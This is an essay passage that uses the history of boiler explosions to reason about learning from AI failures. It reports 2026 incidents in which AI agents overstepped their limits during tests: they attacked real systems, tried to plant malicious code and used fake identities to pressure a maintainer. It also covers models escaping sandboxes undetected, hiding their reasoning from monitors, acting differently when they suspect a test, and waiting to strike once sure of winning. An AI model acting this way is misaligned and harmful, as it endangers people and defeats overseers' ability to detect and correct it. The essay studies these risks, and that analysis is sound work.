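*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes a more hopeful comparison with earlier inventions. They expect AI to spread gradually, because organisations have to change how they work to use it and are cautious where mistakes have serious consequences. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors. If AI follows the same course, people will have time to notice problems and write rules.

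Boilers also spread over decades, and safety rules still lagged behind the explosions, so slow adoption does not guarantee that people learn in time. The argument also has a gap for AI, because the companies that build the strongest models are among the first to use them, and caution at a bank or hospital does not slow that use.

In November 2026 the British government published a letter to the prime minister from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post about the letter, reports some of the letter's figures. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, says each of its researchers now directs an average of almost six eight-hour days of work by AI agents for every day of their own, up from half a day at the start of the year. Anthropic says AI leads 26 per cent of its research and development under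 human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. If that pace continues, people will have about half as long to learn from each level of ability before the next arrives. But AI can also speed up safety research, and the models may be improving more slowly on harder tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor may still be right about AI in the wider economy, but a fatal failure could begin inside a company long before most people have adopted the technology.

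### If any explosion could have been the last

Suppose that every failure has the same chance, p, of ending everything, and that the outcomes are independent. The chance of surviving n failures is then

(1 − p)ⁿ

The chance of surviving all 904 failures is (1 − p)⁹⁰⁴. For this to be at least 0.5, p can be no higher than 1 − 0.5^(1/904), or about 0.00077 (1 in 1,300). If p were 1 in 100, the chance would be about 1 in 8,800.

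The table shows the same calculation for other points in the boiler record. The last row uses American explosions since 1880, and the others use British ones since 1800.

| Failures up to | Number | Highest p for an even chance of survival | Highest p for a 90 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first British proposal for boiler inspection, 1817 | up to 14 | 1 in 21 | 1 in 130 |
| The start of the Manchester association, 1855 | about 300 | 1 in 430 | 1 in 2,800 |
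| The end of the parliamentary figures, 1869 | 904 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 8,600 |
| The ASME code, 1915 | about 6,000 | 1 in 8,700 | 1 in 57,000 |

Boilers became safe after many explosions, and that process would have been a terrible gamble if each explosion had carried even a small chance of being final. This supports the view that people cannot repeat the process with superintelligence. The boiler record does not show how likely an AI failure is to be final, or that people need hundreds of failures to learn, since many boilers exploded after somebody had proposed a remedy.

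The number 904 is also somewhat arbitrary. It covers recorded explosions in one country up to a particular year, and it counts an explosion that hurt nobody the same as one that killed ten people. For AI, the choice of what to count matters even more. A chatbot that gives a wrong answer has no chance of taking over the world, so counting millions of such failures would be meaningless. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* makes a similar point about a shoe company, whose founders get many tries at making a good shoe but only one at the company. If only one AI failure can ever be final, the chance of surviving it is 1 − p, and the other 903 don't affect the calculation.

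Independence is a strong assumption too. Developers may learn from each failure and lower p, or build more powerful AIs and raise it. Many copies of one model may also share the same fault. Leveson described a similar problem in aircraft software. Manufacturers had separate teams write several versions of a program and took a vote among the outputs, assuming the versions would fail in different situations. Experiments cast doubt on that assumption.

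Shared faults change the odds of surviving many failures, even if the average danger per failure stays the same. If each AI failure independently has a 1 in 1,300 chance of being final, the chance of surviving 904 failures is 50 per cent. Suppose instead there is a 50 per cent chance that no failure can be final and a 50 per cent chance that each has a 1 in 650 chance of being final. The average is still 1 in 1,300, but survival is certain in the first case and 25 per cent likely in the second, so the overall chance of survival rises to 62 per cent.

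### Why survivors see a clean record

If a thousand worlds each went through 904 failures, and each failure had a 1 in 1,300 chance of ending the world, about half the worlds would end. Historians in the other half would correctly report that none of the 904 failures ended the world, and they would report the same if the technology had never been able to. Philosophers disagree about how much people can infer from their own survival, but it would be unwise to treat a clean record as proof of safety, because anyone alive to read the record would find it clean.

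This hardly matters for boilers. The energy stored in a boiler limits the damage it can do, so we know without a historical record that it can't destroy the world, but nobody can set such a limit for a superintelligence.

Near misses partly solve the problem, because survivors can count them. If a technology sometimes produces failures big enough to kill everyone, it will usually produce more that come close. British boiler explosions before 1870 killed fewer than two people each on average, and even the *Sultana* killed about 1,700. But an AI that waits until it is confident of winning might leave no near misses, so a long period without incidents would look the same whether the AI was safe or waiting.

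Hindsight also affects the choice of comparison. People use the steam engine as an example of an easy problem because they know that engineers eventually solved it, which the passengers on the *Moselle* could not have known in 1838.

### Surviving failures and noticing them

Surviving a failure is only the first of six conditions for learning from it as engineers learned from boilers. People also have to notice the failure, explain it, see enough similar cases to find a pattern, learn something that applies to stronger systems, and turn the lesson into rules that somebody enforces. Boilers met most of these conditions, though some only after many years. The AI incidents of 2026 give an early idea of how far AI meets them.

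AISI's incident began during a routine test of hacking skills in July. Researchers asked AI agents to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and gave them internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

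This was the kind of survivable failure that optimists expect. Testers saw an AI deceive people while it was still weak enough for one alert person to stop it. But AISI wrote that the margin had been narrow in several cases, and that people's vigilance had prevented harm where no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent. Surviving this AI's failure is therefore limited evidence that people would survive the next one's.

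Nobody could overlook a boiler explosion, but the misconduct at AISI went on for three days before anyone noticed. The institute's general security monitoring picked up data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and AISI stopped the tests within an hour. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI also searched close to four million messages from past tests for anything similar it had missed.

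Anthropic also had trouble finding failures. In late July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, it disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. The search had missed some relevant transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. AI developers have a big advantage over boiler investigators because they can keep a record of nearly everything a system did before it failed, but they also have far more to read. ai-monitor's post says about 30,000 AI agents work at the same time on Anthropic's internal platform.

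Developers therefore use AIs to monitor other AIs by reading their actions and written reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) warns that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. One is AIs' need to write out their reasoning on hard problems. A Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), says that an OpenAI model, without written working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take about six minutes.

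AISI also asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what an AI can do. The monitor had access only to the models' actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of attempts by Mythos 5.2, a newer Anthropic model, succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. But Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 per cent of its runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16 per cent of all runs. The monitor detected nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps.

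Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that some of these properties are weakening faster than they had expected. However, the models were following instructions to escape, with their safeguards off, and AISI had no figures on how often AIs hide their reasoning in ordinary use. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) says that models may be getting safer and harder to monitor at the same time. If so, it will be difficult to confirm that they are safer, because a monitor may see the same thing whether an AI is behaving well or successfully hiding misbehaviour.

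### Explaining failures and repeating them

Engineers took decades to agree on why boilers exploded, and Anthropic also revised its explanation of its incidents. In July it described them as closer to operational failures, because a misconfiguration had connected the models to the real internet and the models had written that they believed it was a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real, but it could not find a single root cause in their training.

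Researchers reached this view with an experiment that no boiler investigator could have done. They restarted Mythos 5 from the middle of an incident, changed the evidence it was given and watched what it did. Clearer signs that the target was real made the model more likely to admit that it might do harm, but barely changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

AISI's own investigators reached similar conclusions in October in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). They found that the model often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They saw similar results in models from other companies.

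These findings can support either side. The researchers learned a lot within three months, using copies of the system that had failed. But they relied heavily on the model's written reasoning, which was part of the problem. Anthropic found that one of its monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning would have led the monitor, too, to conclude that nothing was real. Other monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably.

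AI failures are also easy to repeat, whereas nineteenth-century engineers could not blow up the same boiler repeatedly, changing one part each time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of AISI's 43 runs with that model. When Anthropic ran a simulated version of one of its own incidents many times, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in about 80 per cent of the runs, while two newer models did so in about 30 per cent.

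But the newer models did harm only after stating, correctly in this case, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic was cautious about applying the result to the real world. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because training had improved them or because they could tell that they were being tested. Repeating the same test would not settle this, since each repetition would give the models another chance to recognise it.

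### Learning about stronger systems from weaker ones

The formula for hoop stress works at both 10 psi and 1,000 psi, so a boilermaker could learn something about high pressure from a low-pressure boiler. Stronger boilers still had unexpected problems, such as cracks under lapped seams, but the basic physics did not change.

Some lessons about AI have held up as models grew stronger. In early 2024 Hubinger put the chance of catastrophe from *pre-training*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, at 5 to 10 per cent. By late 2025 he had lowered it to 1 to 5 per cent, because much larger models had not developed dangerous goals of their own at that stage. He learned this without anyone dying. His greatest fear, at 20 to 25 per cent, was training AIs to pursue long-term goals in the world, such as running a business, but companies had done too little of this to produce evidence.

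Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes a similar caution from Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, who says the field is still working "on easy mode" because its models are not really superhuman. Jordan Taylor, an AISI researcher writing in a personal capacity in May 2026, thought people could usually catch an AI that deliberately misbehaved, but that oversight might get harder as models improved.

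AISI's July incident shows how a lesson that was true of weaker models can mislead even experts in AI risk once models improve. The institute had allowed internet access in earlier tests because it judged the risk acceptable for the models of the time. It later admitted that it had not reconsidered this quickly enough as models became more capable. The mistake was survivable, and AISI has since corrected it. Whether that is reassuring depends on how much more capable the next models are.

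### Rules that somebody enforces

AISI quickly made new rules after its failure. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI paused its riskiest tests, restricted internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs tests. It resumed most testing about two months after the incident. American steamboat passengers waited 22 years for a first, weak federal law. But AISI was changing its own practice, which is much easier than making rules for an industry that may not want them.

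The US government is trying something broader. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

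If the audits are effective, outside inspection of AI companies will have begun before a catastrophe, whereas boiler inspection in Britain and the United States began only after catastrophes. But the commitments are voluntary, and auditors may have to start work before anyone has set the standards. Boiler inspection had both weaknesses. The Manchester association's inspectors could only advise, and the steamboat act of 1838 set no standard for inspectors to apply.

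Auditors will also need enough access and the freedom to report what they find. METR had access to Anthropic's internal data for its November assessment, but the published version leaves out most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Anthropic removed it, saying that publication could help other developers speed up. That is a reasonable safety concern, but the removal leaves outsiders with little way to check METR's conclusions. Evaluators are also short of time and computing power, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

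Leveson warned that companies that stand to gain from a particular technique sometimes dominate the committee that writes a safety standard, and that standards requiring specific methods often fall behind the technology. Both warnings apply to AI. If AI keeps improving at twice its earlier rate, the pace METR estimated for Anthropic's models, a code revised every two years, like ASME's, would fall as far behind as one revised every four years at the earlier rate.
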